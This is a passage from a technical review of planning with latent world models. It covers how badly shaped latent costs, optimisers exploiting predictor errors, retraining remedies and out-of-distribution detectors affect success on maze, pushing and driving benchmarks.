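If the cost is at fault, a better cost should improve control without any change to the model. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) uses the term "terminal metric failure" only when the latent state contains the information the task needs, the cost ranks plans poorly, and a different cost improves control with the same model, controller and test cases.

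Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, applied this approach to a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. To examine the cost without any predictions, Singh encoded images of real positions and compared latent distance with straight-line distance:

| True distance | Mean latent distance |
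| --- | --- |
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, the latent distance is almost flat, and from about 120 it falls slightly. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance and may score better by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot ended further from the goal than it had started.

A linear read-out could still recover the dot's position from the same latent states with high accuracy. When Singh used the distance between these positions as the cost, success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. Success reached 98% when the cost came from a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two recorded images are, probably because the network had learned that crossing the wall takes longer. For pairs of positions at the same straight-line distance, it predicted 24% more steps if the wall lay between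 them.

A new cost can itself fail outside its training data. The learned cost did worse on the weights released by the LeWorldModel team, raising success from 14% to only 34%, compared with 70% for the decoded positions. Singh attributes this to the model's predictions drifting further from the encodings of real images. A network trained only on real encodings made errors 74% larger on predicted latent states. Training it on both kinds reduced the increase to 11%, but the 34% was measured after that change, so drift along recorded trajectories can't be the whole explanation.

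*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* applies a fixed read-out to observed and predicted states. The read-out's score for detecting a task-relevant signal falls from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 predicted steps, and the paper concludes that the transition model loses the information. But the improvement after Singh's retraining suggests that a read-out can fail on predicted states that still contain the information.

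The published numbers don't fit Singh's further claim that the models with the lowest prediction error were the worst at planning for distant goals. The model with an error of 0.12 solved 26% of the tasks, while one with an error of 0.41 solved 14%. The four models did rank in the same order by success as by the quality of their latent distance, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, changed the cost for a different kind of model. Their encoder is I-JEPA, a vision network already trained on ordinary images, and they keep the encoder and predictor frozen. A small network, the adapter, transforms the predicted latent state and the goal latent state before the planner computes the distance between them. The predictor still receives the original latent states.

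At first the adapter changes nothing, so the first plans use the ordinary cost. The ball starts close to the goal, where this cost works well. In a successful run, later images should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so training adjusts the adapter to give the later images a lower cost. Failed runs supply further comparisons. Then the ball starts further away, and the process repeats. The method requires knowing which runs succeeded, but not the shortest route to the goal.

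They tested the result on 50 start-goal pairs in each of two mazes, with the same planner settings for both costs. DotWall has two rooms connected by a doorway, and PointMaze here is a U-shaped corridor.

| Test cases | Original cost | With adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 (82%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
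| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from goals behind a wall or around a bend, where visual similarity should mislead the planner. In DotWall, adding the adapter solved 22 more cases and caused no new failures.

Success with a new cost doesn't prove that the old cost was badly shaped, because the new cost may also reduce the effect of prediction errors if they lie mostly in directions of the latent space that it ignores. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore compared both costs on images of real positions, where no prediction is involved. In 16 cases with the wall and doorway in new places, the original cost put positions in the other room in the right order 48.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The new cost raised this to 77.1%. This is good evidence that the original cost was badly shaped, although they didn't test planning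 in the new layouts.

Failures like these could also come from too little search. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) tested this explanation with LeWorldModel by comparing a straight-line cost with one that measures distance along the region that real latent states occupy. The straight-line cost performed worse even with four times as many CEM candidates.

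### Distant goals and unexecuted steps

Whether a cost is badly shaped also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. The ordinary latent cost is zero at the goal, so a plan that reaches the goal has the lowest cost. If the goal lies beyond the planning horizon, the planner has to compare unfinished plans, and a necessary detour can increase the cost.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, removed prediction errors by planning with the simulator. They scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. With plans five steps long, success on 16 Metaworld tasks fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. Their learned model reached 40% for targets twenty steps away, so a better predictor would have made little difference.

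If $J$ is also the distance of the hand and objects from their targets, the two-part test detects no problem here, because all three costs agree. $J$ has to measure the remaining work, such as the length of the shortest legal route or the number of steps an expert would still need. The test would then identify the distance as a badly shaped cost.

The test can also miss a failure if it checks only the end of the plan. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, examine planners that optimise $H$ steps but execute only the first $K$ before replanning. The usual cost scores the state after step $H$, which the robot may never reach.

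Suppose a dot is three steps from its goal, and the planner plans $H=5$ steps ahead and executes $K=2$ of them before replanning. "Go now, then stay" and "wait for two steps, then go" both end at the goal with zero cost. If the planner picks the second plan, the dot waits for two steps and the planner faces the same choice again. Both plans would pass the two-part test if the dot carried them out in full, so one also has to compare the costs after step $K$.

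Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state after step $K$ repaired planning with LeWorldModel-style models on Push-T and Two-Room. Summing costs along the rollout substantially improved planning on a broader set of standard tasks. On a version of Two-Room with a distant door, where the way to the goal is deceptive, their best single-number latent cost reached only 26.5%.

Giving the planner intermediate waypoints and a local controller to reach them raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%. The improvement supports their view that the learned representation was usable, but the change affected both the targets and how the robot moved between them. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so it's hard to say how much the world model contributed.

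### Attributing a failure to unfamiliar states

These results weaken the common argument that unfamiliar states caused a planner's failure if keeping the planner near the training data helps. Staying near demonstrations also helps when the cost doesn't account for the wall, because the demonstrations go through the door. Demonstrations can also help a weak search. Most of DINO-WM's original failures on Push-T were cases where CEM had never tried a plan for which the model predicted a lower cost. When Jia and colleagues started CEM from demonstrated sequences, successes rose from 62 to 80 out of 96.

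*IMWM* (2026) shows that such search failures can persist without any prediction error. Perfect dynamics barely improved its planner under the same search budget and worsened results on one task.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* describes the risk as a plan that has a lower predicted cost than a recorded one and lies outside the data support. This risk is real, but a plan can meet both conditions without a prediction failure. For example, a plan that moves the arm without the cup could meet them even if the model predicted its outcome perfectly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* names two causes of failure, unfamiliar states and a cost landscape full of poor local minima. Comparing the model with the simulator helps to separate them.

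To attribute a planning failure to unfamiliar states, a paper would need to show that the real latent cost would have ranked the plans correctly, since otherwise the cost may be at fault. It would also need to show that prediction errors grow as plans move away from the data, since otherwise the predictor may be poor everywhere. You and colleagues reported a near-zero correlation between validation loss and success, but this doesn't settle the cause, because a badly shaped cost can limit success however accurate the predictor is.

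Optimistic errors outside the training data are still a danger. The clearest cases of a badly shaped cost come from simple mazes with dots and balls, while in the Metaworld manipulation tasks the evidence points to prediction failure. Improving the cost also does not change the predictor, so a plan that goes through a wall still gets a low cost if the model predicts that the robot will reach the other side.

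The goal-image experiments also do not show what happens in planners with learned rewards and values, such as TD-MPC2. One could run a similar test on these planners by applying the value function to the predicted latent state and to the encoding of the real image, then comparing both estimates with the return the robot then receives.

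## Gradient planners, and retraining the model against their errors

A gradient-based planner changes every action in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, even where the real outcome doesn't improve. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In planning, the action sequence corresponds to the image and the predicted cost to the classifier's score.

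### Why gradients find errors that samples miss

Suppose a plan consists of 25 actions with two numbers each. Changing any one of the 50 numbers by 0.1 in the right direction lowers the predicted cost by 0.01 and doesn't change the true cost. The gradient gives the right direction for all 50 at once, so a single step lowers the predicted cost by 0.5. If a planner picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the predicted cost typically moves by about 0.07, up or down. The best of 300 random sets of directions lowers it by about 0.2.

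In a 224 by 224 colour image, which has about 150,000 numbers, a step along the gradient has nearly 400 times the effect of a typical random step, but in the plan it has only seven times the effect. CEM also samples over many rounds, so it can make up much of the difference. The analogy with images therefore makes sampling look safer than it is.

Sampling offers some protection against narrow errors. If a false dip in the predicted cost covers a tenth of the range in each of ten coordinates, it takes up one ten-billionth of the volume, and 9,000 random samples will almost certainly miss it. But a gradient planner that starts on the slope around the dip will descend into it. CEM's protection weakens in later rounds, when it samples from a much smaller region.

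Some gradient planners optimise the intermediate latent states as well as the actions. The GRASP planner in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) does this, and penalises any mismatch between a state and the model's prediction for it. The optimiser could then reduce the mismatch by nudging a latent state in a direction to which the predictor is overly sensitive. GRASP prevents this by blocking the gradient through the predictor's state input, so that a step's prediction error can change the action and the next state but not the state it started from. GRASP doesn't change the model, and the optimiser can still exploit errors in how the model responds to actions.

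### The model-simulator gap

To measure how far gradient planning exploits DINO-WM, Agrawal and colleagues use the cost gap $\Delta(u)$, the gap between a plan's predicted cost and its true cost. They compute the true cost by running the plan in a simulator and encoding the final image.

On PointMaze, the gap grows under gradient planning and stays near zero under CEM. Both planners use the same model, so the model must be accurate enough on the plans CEM settles on but not on those the gradient planner finds. The growing gap is also evidence against the usual explanation for poor gradient planning, that the search gets stuck in a local minimum. A stuck plan has a high predicted cost as well as a high real one, so its gap can be small.

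PointMaze is a favourable case for CEM. Tian and colleagues ran CEM for 30 rounds on several released models and executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. They counted the problems that an earlier plan had solved but the final plan did not.

| Model and task | Solved in some round | Failed by the final plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 50 | 0 (0%) |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 46 | 0 (0%) |
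| DINO-WM, Wall | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 137 | 64 (47%) |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 178 | 15 (8%) |

On Wall, where a dot has to pass through a door between two rooms, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. So CEM can also exploit a model's errors. The percentages in the table overstate the damage somewhat, because a plan that hovers around the success threshold will pass in some rounds and fail in others. On Cube, the success rate fell only from 68% to 64% overall.

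### Retraining on the outcomes of the planner's own plans

Agrawal and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which continue training an existing DINO-WM predictor while keeping the encoder fixed. The first is Online World Modeling.

1. Take a start and a goal from a recorded trajectory, and let the gradient planner find a plan with the current model.
2. Execute the plan in the simulator, whether or not it is any good.
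3. Encode the resulting images, which gives the latent states that the plan really leads to.
4. Add these transitions to the training data and train the predictor on them.

In the earlier example of a dot and a wall, the planner would propose the straight plan, the simulator would stop the dot at the wall, and the training data would gain the collision it had lacked. The method is a form of dataset aggregation, an older technique in which a learner collects new data from the situations its own decisions lead to.

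The team generated 6,000 simulator trajectories this way for Push-T, 500 for PointMaze and 1,920 for Wall. Simulating 25 steps took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds in the learned model. On a real robot, each trajectory would be a physical attempt, including those that cause collisions. At half a minute each, 6,000 attempts would take 50 hours.

### Training on worst-case perturbations

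The second remedy, Adversarial World Modeling, needs no simulator. It takes a recorded transition, changes the latent state and the action slightly in the way that hurts the prediction most, and trains the predictor to give the recorded next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(z_t,a_t,z_{t+1})}\;\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon_z,\;\|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|_2^2 .$$

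Here $f_\theta$ is the predictor, $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are the perturbations, and the radii $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ limit how far any single number may move. (In practice, the method perturbs the predictor's internal encoding of the action.)

Finding the exact maximum would take a long inner search for every training example. The method approximates it with one gradient step:

$$\delta_z\approx\epsilon_z\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{z}\mathcal L),\qquad \delta_a\approx\epsilon_a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{a}\mathcal L),$$

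where $\mathcal L$ is the prediction loss. Each number moves by the full radius in whichever direction increases the loss. This is a standard way of making image classifiers robust to adversarial examples. The predictor then trains on the perturbed inputs, and the next batch gets new perturbations.

The training target is usually slightly wrong, because a perturbed action really leads to a different next state. This need not harm the model if the perturbation is small. Suppose the true rule is "position plus action", every recorded action has size 1, and the model predicts "position plus $w$ times action". If the action is perturbed by up to $\epsilon$, the worst-case error is $|1-w|+\epsilon|w|$. For any $\epsilon$ below 1, this error is smallest at $w=1$, the correct rule. For $\epsilon$ above 1, it is smallest at $w=0$, so the model learns to ignore the action. The perturbation radius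 $\epsilon$ therefore has to stay well below the size of real differences between actions. Agrawal and colleagues scale the radius to the standard deviation of a training batch and report stable results for up to 1 standard deviation for actions and 0.5 for latent states.

The perturbations cover only a small neighbourhood around each recorded transition. They can remove sharp false dips in predicted cost near the data, but they don't train the model to predict collisions that are absent from the recordings.

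### Success rates

The revised paper reports these success rates, in percent, from 50 trials per task. The gradient planner uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, and replans during execution.

| Model and planner | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, gradient | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Retrained on outcomes, gradient | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Adversarial training, gradient | 92 | 98 | 96 |
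| Original model, CEM | 92 | 92 | 82 |

With adversarial training, gradient planning matches CEM on Push-T and outperforms it on Wall, in about a tenth of the computing time. The lead on PointMaze is three trials out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. The planners also minimise different costs. CEM uses the distance from the last predicted state to the goal, while the gradient planner uses a weighted sum of the distances along the whole rollout, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

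CEM also benefits from the retraining. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, CEM reached 92%, 98% and 94% with the adversarially trained model. Replanning still makes a large difference. On Wall, the gradient planner with this model solved 34% of trials when it planned only once and 94% when it replanned.

The same version tests adversarial training on two harder tasks, in which a simulated arm pushes a rope or a pile of particles into a given shape. Scores measure distance from the goal shape, so lower is better. Gradient planning improved from 1.73 to 0.93 on the rope and from 0.30 to 0.24 on the particles. CEM improved on the rope (0.93 to 0.82) but got worse on the particles (0.22 to 0.28). With IRIS, a different type of world model, gradient planning's success rate on Wall rose only from 0% to 8%, so adversarial training doesn't fix a model that plans poorly to begin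 with.

The first version was more favorable to retraining on outcomes, stating that both methods beat the original model under plain gradient descent on all three tasks. The results in its appendix don't support this as a general rule. When the starting plan came from a small network instead of random actions, and the planner used Adam with replanning, the model retrained on outcomes did slightly worse than the original on Push-T (82% against 84%) and clearly worse on PointMaze (46% against 54%) and Wall (22% against 32%). The adversarial results also changed between the versions, from 94% to 98% on PointMaze and from 94% to 96% on Wall.

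### Is missing data the main cause?

Retraining on outcomes adds real data where the planner goes, but success stayed the same on two of three tasks. Adversarial training adds no new recordings, yet it improved success on all three. Agrawal and colleagues infer that missing data coverage is not the main cause of the failures, which seems to contradict the claim that unfamiliar states cause them.

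The two can be reconciled, because adversarial training also trains the predictor on unfamiliar states. A perturbed latent state isn't in any recording and probably doesn't correspond to any possible image. Training on it extends the region where the predictor makes sensible predictions, though the targets are approximate rather than real outcomes. Retraining on outcomes can't reach such states, because its inputs are encodings of images the simulator produced. A DINO-WM latent state has 75,264 numbers, so the predicted states that the predictor takes as input during a rollout can differ from every encoding in many ways.

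A measurement in the first version fits this explanation. On Push-T, the original model's one-step error was larger for the planner's actions than for recorded ones, and both kinds of retraining removed the difference. So the model retrained on outcomes learned about the planner's actions, but its success rate in the table is still 76%. Every prediction in this measurement starts from a real simulator image, so the results don't include errors that arise when the predictor runs on its own outputs. I'd want to see the same comparison for full rollouts before ruling coverage out.

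The unchanged success rates are weak evidence. With 50 trials each, two results of 76% are compatible with a true difference of about 17 points in either direction, if the trials are independent. They therefore don't rule out a gain as large as the 16 points from adversarial training on that task. Retraining on outcomes clearly helped on PointMaze, so missing data evidently mattered there. With goals 50 steps away, retraining on outcomes raised the success rate from the original model's 70% to 96%, compared with 88% for adversarial training.

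On Wall, a different problem, faulty data, causes at least some of the errors. Neither more coverage nor more robustness addresses it directly. DINO-WM receives the robot's recorded position along with the image, and Tian and colleagues found that these positions disagree with the images in the released Wall data. The plans that CEM wrongly prefers exploit this mismatch. Without replanning, a model fine-tuned on corrected positions solved 82% of the problems, compared with 39% for the original. Agrawal and colleagues had also failed to reproduce the published 74% for CEM on this task and got 32%. Unfamiliar actions contributed too, since limiting every sampled action to the range of the training data raised success from 39% to 52%.

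Adversarial training also makes the predictor smoother, which may help apart from any effect on false optimism, because a smoother cost is easier to search. The experiments show that collecting the planner's outcomes once is often not enough, but they don't show that the model was reliable in unfamiliar states.

### Updating the model during control

Both remedies finish before the robot starts its task, whereas *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the model while the robot works. The planner optimises 25 actions, the robot executes the first five, and a new image shows their actual result. The model then takes one gradient step to reduce its prediction error on the five most recent transitions, and the planner replans with the updated model. The update changes only the last layers of the encoder and predictor and adds at most 0.03 seconds per plan. Every new episode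 starts from the original weights.

Replanning alone can't help when the arm is pressed against the cupboard, but AdaJEPA can help because it gets a training example in which the arm pushed and nothing moved.

The largest gains came from pushing blocks of different shapes. On the T-shaped block, which was in the training data, the frozen model solved 50% of trials and the adapted versions up to 88%. On a square block, which wasn't, success rose from 20% to as much as 51%. Both upper figures are the best of many settings. In mazes, the standard settings gave these success rates, in percent:

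| Test | Planner | Frozen | Adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar maze and physics | Gradient | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Familiar maze and physics | CEM | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| Lighter ball | Gradient | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| Lighter ball | CEM | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| Stronger damping | Gradient | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Stronger damping | CEM | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| New maze layouts | Gradient | 53.3 | 66.0 |
| New maze layouts | CEM | 49.3 | 55.3 |

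Each figure covers 150 episodes, so the differences for lighter balls and stronger damping are within the noise. In the new layouts, updating the predictor's first layer instead of its last raised success further, to 78.7% and 70.7%.

Much of the benefit of adaptation seems to come from correcting a weak model rather than from coping with unfamiliar scenes. Averaged across training-set sizes, adaptation raised success by over 30 percentage points for shapes in the training data and by over 15 for new ones. With a model trained on 1,000 trajectories of a single shape, it raised success on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%, while a frozen model trained on 16 times as many trajectories reached 43.5%. On standard Push-T, where the frozen models already did well, it added between 1 and 7 points.

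AdaJEPA learns from an action only after the robot has executed it. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, the error shows up only once the cup has fallen. The tests hardly penalise such mistakes. In the shape experiments, the goal was 25 steps away and the robot had up to 150 actions, in 30 rounds of five, to reach it. A wrong push wasted time but broke nothing, and all the tests were in simulation.

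The update can also change predictions that were already correct. Suppose a model predicts "position plus $w$ times action" with $w=1$, and a dot pushes against a wall without moving. An update that halves the error sets $w$ to 0.5, and the model then predicts that backing away from the wall will move the dot only half as far as it really does. A neural network can in principle learn the two cases separately, but a single gradient step on five transitions doesn't guarantee that it will. Results in the familiar maze barely changed, which is reassuring on this point. The update can't help if the prediction was correct and the cost was badly shaped, because there is no prediction error to learn from.

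### Shaping the latent space

Some models, such as LeWorldModel, constrain their latent states from the start by pushing the distribution of those states towards a standard Gaussian. It is hard to test directly whether points in 192 dimensions follow a Gaussian, so Maes and colleagues project the latent states of a training batch onto 1,024 random directions and measure how far each set of projected values is from a one-dimensional Gaussian. They add the average of these distances to the training loss with a weight of 0.1. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies using projections, because it implies that a distribution whose projections are Gaussian in every direction is itself Gaussian.

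Giving latent states a known distribution is meant to prevent collapse, but it also helps identify abnormal predictions. A vector from a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions almost always has a length close to 13.9, so a predicted latent state with a length of 30 would be easy to recognise as abnormal.

A latent state can have a normal length and still be out of distribution. Five numbers describe a Push-T scene: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. A smooth encoder therefore maps all possible scenes onto a surface with at most five dimensions, and most points of length 13.9 in the 192-dimensional space lie far from it. The constraint applies to encodings of training images, and it doesn't force a rollout under untried actions to stay on that surface, let alone reach the right point on it.

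TD-MPC2 instead puts a hard limit on the latent values. It splits the latent vector into groups and normalises each group so that its numbers are positive and add up to one. The squared distance between two such groups is at most 2, so the error in a predicted latent state stays bounded during a rollout. This keeps training and prediction stable, but a predicted state can still be a combination of allowed values that never occurred in training. The value function can also be badly wrong within these limits, as the overestimates on the humanoid tasks show.

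An unfamiliar scene can have a latent state similar to those seen in training. When Wang and colleagues decoded AdaJEPA's predictions into images, blocks of unseen shapes appeared as similar shapes from the training data, and a red block appeared grey, its colour in training.

The Gaussian constraint didn't stop CEM from exploiting LeWorldModel on Reacher and Cube. Tian and colleagues found that for 95% of the plans that went wrong on Cube, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image's latent state. Only 3% of the actions were outside the recorded range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

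## Measuring how unfamiliar a predicted step is

A detector that checks only the final state of a plan would have missed nearly all the plans that went wrong on Cube. A detector can instead score each step of a rollout as the model predicts it. It takes some combination of the current latent state, the action and the predicted next state, and outputs a number that should be high when the step is unlike the training data.

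### The car that escapes from an obstacle

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a simulated car to show why the choice of input matters. The car moves at a constant speed and can only steer. Its world model learns from images that show two obstacles, a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the car never enters the rectangle in those images.

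When the researchers roll out a sequence of actions that steers the car into the rectangle, the predicted car enters it. In the next prediction, the car is in free space somewhere else.

A detector that checks only this last latent state does not flag it, because the recordings contain plenty of cars on free ground. The transition is unfamiliar, as with the robot arm's 40 cm jump. No recording combines a car at the edge of the rectangle with an action that takes it inside, and a detector that receives both the current latent state and the action can flag this. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses this kind of scoring because a safety policy can otherwise exploit such jumps and overestimate how safe it is.

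### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses an input into fewer numbers and a decoder trained to reconstruct the input from them. It trains on familiar inputs, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector outputs the difference between an input and its reconstruction.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use this score to find corrupted camera images. They average the absolute difference over the whole image and reject a frame if the result is five standard deviations above the average for normal driving.

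A planner has no image of the future to compare with, so during planning the autoencoder has to restore latent states. One planner adds the resulting error to its planning cost. If the autoencoder receives only the predicted state, it will not flag the escaped car as unfamiliar, because a car on free ground is easy to restore. It can also restore things it has never seen. If it has learned to copy edges and colours, it may copy those of an unknown object just as well.

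### Estimated density

A density model learns how common each region of the latent space is in the training data. It takes a latent state, with or without an action, and outputs a probability density. A low density means that the input is unfamiliar.

The simplest version fits one Gaussian to all the data, but the fit can be very poor. Suppose the latent state is a dot's position and half of the recordings come from each of two rooms. The fitted Gaussian then peaks at the wall between the rooms, where the dot never is. Seo and colleagues use a more flexible model, a neural spline flow, which bends a simple distribution into a complicated one. But their car's latent state has 544 numbers, and it is hard to estimate a density in so many dimensions from limited recordings.

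*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) scores the predicted next state given the current one. A jump out of an obstacle then looks improbable even if both states are common, because they never follow each other. The network is trained on real pairs of consecutive latent states. Training adds random noise to the second state of each pair, and the network learns to output a correction that points back towards the clean state. At test time, the world model's prediction takes the place of the noisy state. The longer the correction, the further the prediction probably lies from any state that could follow the current one.

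They tested this on DINO-WM without changing the model. They ran its predictor on held-out recordings, counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong, and computed how often a wrong prediction got a higher score than a right one. (Guessing would give 0.50.)

| Detector | Wall | PointMaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Gaussian | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Next state given the current one | 0.80 | 0.69 |

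The detector clearly responds to errors, but on PointMaze it would still get about three in ten of these comparisons wrong.

Adding the action to the network's input didn't improve the result on Wall, which stayed at 0.80. This is compatible with the car example, where the pair of states already shows that a jump is impossible, whatever the action was. The test also used held-out recordings, so it probably contained few of the strange actions that a planner produces. The action should matter when the predicted move is possible but would result from a different action, for example when the car steers left and the model predicts a right turn.

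This detector misses errors where the predicted state is one the dot could really have reached, such as a position a little too far along an open corridor. This also limits how much predictions can be repaired. When Alrasheed and colleagues moved each prediction in the direction their network proposed, almost every prediction improved, but the average error fell by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. They did not test whether these corrections improve planning.

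### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of predictors that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Each one predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and the action, and the detector outputs the variance of these predictions. The variance tends to be higher on unfamiliar steps, because training moves all the predictions towards the recorded outcome on familiar steps but does not force them to agree elsewhere.

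The predictors can still all make the same wrong prediction. If five predictors learn the rule "position plus action" from recordings without collisions, all five predict that the dot will pass through the wall, and the variance of their predictions is zero.

Randomness can cause the opposite mistake, making a familiar step look unfamiliar. Suppose a block sometimes sticks and sometimes slides when the robot pushes it. With limited data, each predictor learns a slightly different average outcome, so the variance between predictors can be high even for a push that appears many times in the recordings. A filter that relies on this variance may then stop the robot from doing things it has done before.

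### Subtracting the randomness

Seo and colleagues try to remove this part with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. Each of the $K$ predictors now outputs a Gaussian $f_k$, with a mean for the next latent state and a variance for the randomness it expects. The score is

$$u=H_2\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H_2(f_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz .$$

$H_2$ is the quadratic Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Squaring the density gives most weight to regions where the density is high, so a narrow distribution has a large integral of the squared density and a low entropy.

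The first term is the entropy of the mixture of all the Gaussians, which is the distribution one gets by picking a predictor at random and drawing a next state from it. This entropy includes both the randomness within each Gaussian and the differences between predictors. The second term is the average entropy of the individual Gaussians, which includes only the randomness, so subtracting it leaves the part due to disagreement. The quadratic version has an exact formula for Gaussians, so computing it requires no sampling.

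For two predictors in one dimension with means $d$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the score simplifies to

$$u=-\log\frac{1+e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}.$$

Suppose the two means are 1 cm apart. If both predicted distributions are narrow, with $\sigma=0.1$ cm, the score is 0.69, the maximum for two predictors. If both are wide, with $\sigma=2$ cm, the score is 0.03. The plain ensemble score is the same in both cases because the variance of the two means doesn't change.

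However, the score now depends on sensible noise predictions. If the predictors wrongly predict no noise, even a tiny difference between their means counts as full disagreement. If two predictors give the same mean, but one predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 cm and the other 10 cm, the score is about −0.95, which is lower than the zero for perfect agreement. The difference of entropies therefore separates model uncertainty from randomness only approximately.

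### Comparing the detectors

Seo and colleagues compared these scores in a version of the car task where the car fails if it strays more than 0.6 m to either side. None of the 1,000 training recordings includes a failure, so every failure is unfamiliar. The ensemble has ten members.

The researchers used each detector to train a safety value function, which estimates whether the car can still avoid trouble from its current state. They then compared these estimates with an exact calculation from the true dynamics. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns below. The last column shows results from driving the car with the resulting controller.

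| Detector | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density, state alone | 99% | 56% | 0.77 | 64% |
| Density, state and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 | 77% |
| Largest predicted noise | 78% | 88% | 0.83 | 79% |
| Ensemble variance | 88% | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 93% | 95% | 0.94 | 97% |

A detector that uses only the density of the state classifies 44% of the unsafe states as safe. One would expect this error if the detector can mistake the escaped car's state for a familiar one. Adding the action reduces the share to 13%. (One sentence in the paper's appendix describes the opposite error, safe states that look unfamiliar, but this doesn't fit the paper's own figures.)

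The density of state and action, the ensemble variance and the divergence have balanced accuracies of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, which are too close to rank them. Each is a single figure with no spread across training runs. The car also has little randomness for the divergence to subtract, so this is a weak test of that measure. The result for predicted noise is more informative because it shows that measuring randomness is a poor way to detect what the model hasn't learned.

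The scores differ more in the driving results. Only 77% of drives are safe with the density of state and action, compared with 94% and 97% with the two ensemble scores. This is likely because the controller searches for actions with a high safety value, which leads it to errors that have little effect on an average over all states. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ensemble variance lets fewer unsafe states through than the divergence does and still gives slightly fewer safe drives.

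A detector is most useful when the recordings contain few failures. In another version of the task, the car had to avoid a round obstacle in the centre. The training data combined 1,000 careful drives with a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in crashes. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the safety value function with and without the divergence.

| Random drives | Without detector | With detector |
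| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without a detector, the safety function does no better than guessing when its training data contain no crashes. When the data include 500 random drives, they contain enough crashes that the detector doesn't improve the results.

This version also shows that an unfamiliar step is not always dangerous. Driving away from the obstacle and out of the recorded area is safe, but the detector penalises it because no recording shows what happens there. Seo and colleagues turned the penalty off outside that area, using the car's true position from the simulator. A real robot might not have this information.

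### Choosing a threshold

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Seo and colleagues use conformal calibration, a statistical method that calculates the threshold from familiar data alone.

1. Set aside 500 recordings that the model doesn't train on.
2. Score every step, and for each recording write down the value that 95% of its steps stay below. This gives 500 numbers.
3. Sort them and take number $\lceil 0.95\times 501\rceil=476$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold.

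Suppose a new recording comes from the same source. Its number is equally likely to fall into any of the 501 positions among the old ones, so the chance that it lies at or below the threshold is at least 476/501, or just over 95%. In a familiar drive of 100 steps, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that no more than five steps set off the alarm.

The method counts recordings rather than steps because steps from one recording depend on each other. A stricter rule would use the highest score in each recording, so that it usually flags no familiar steps. Seo and colleagues found that a few noisy scores then push the threshold too high, and the rule misses unfamiliar steps.

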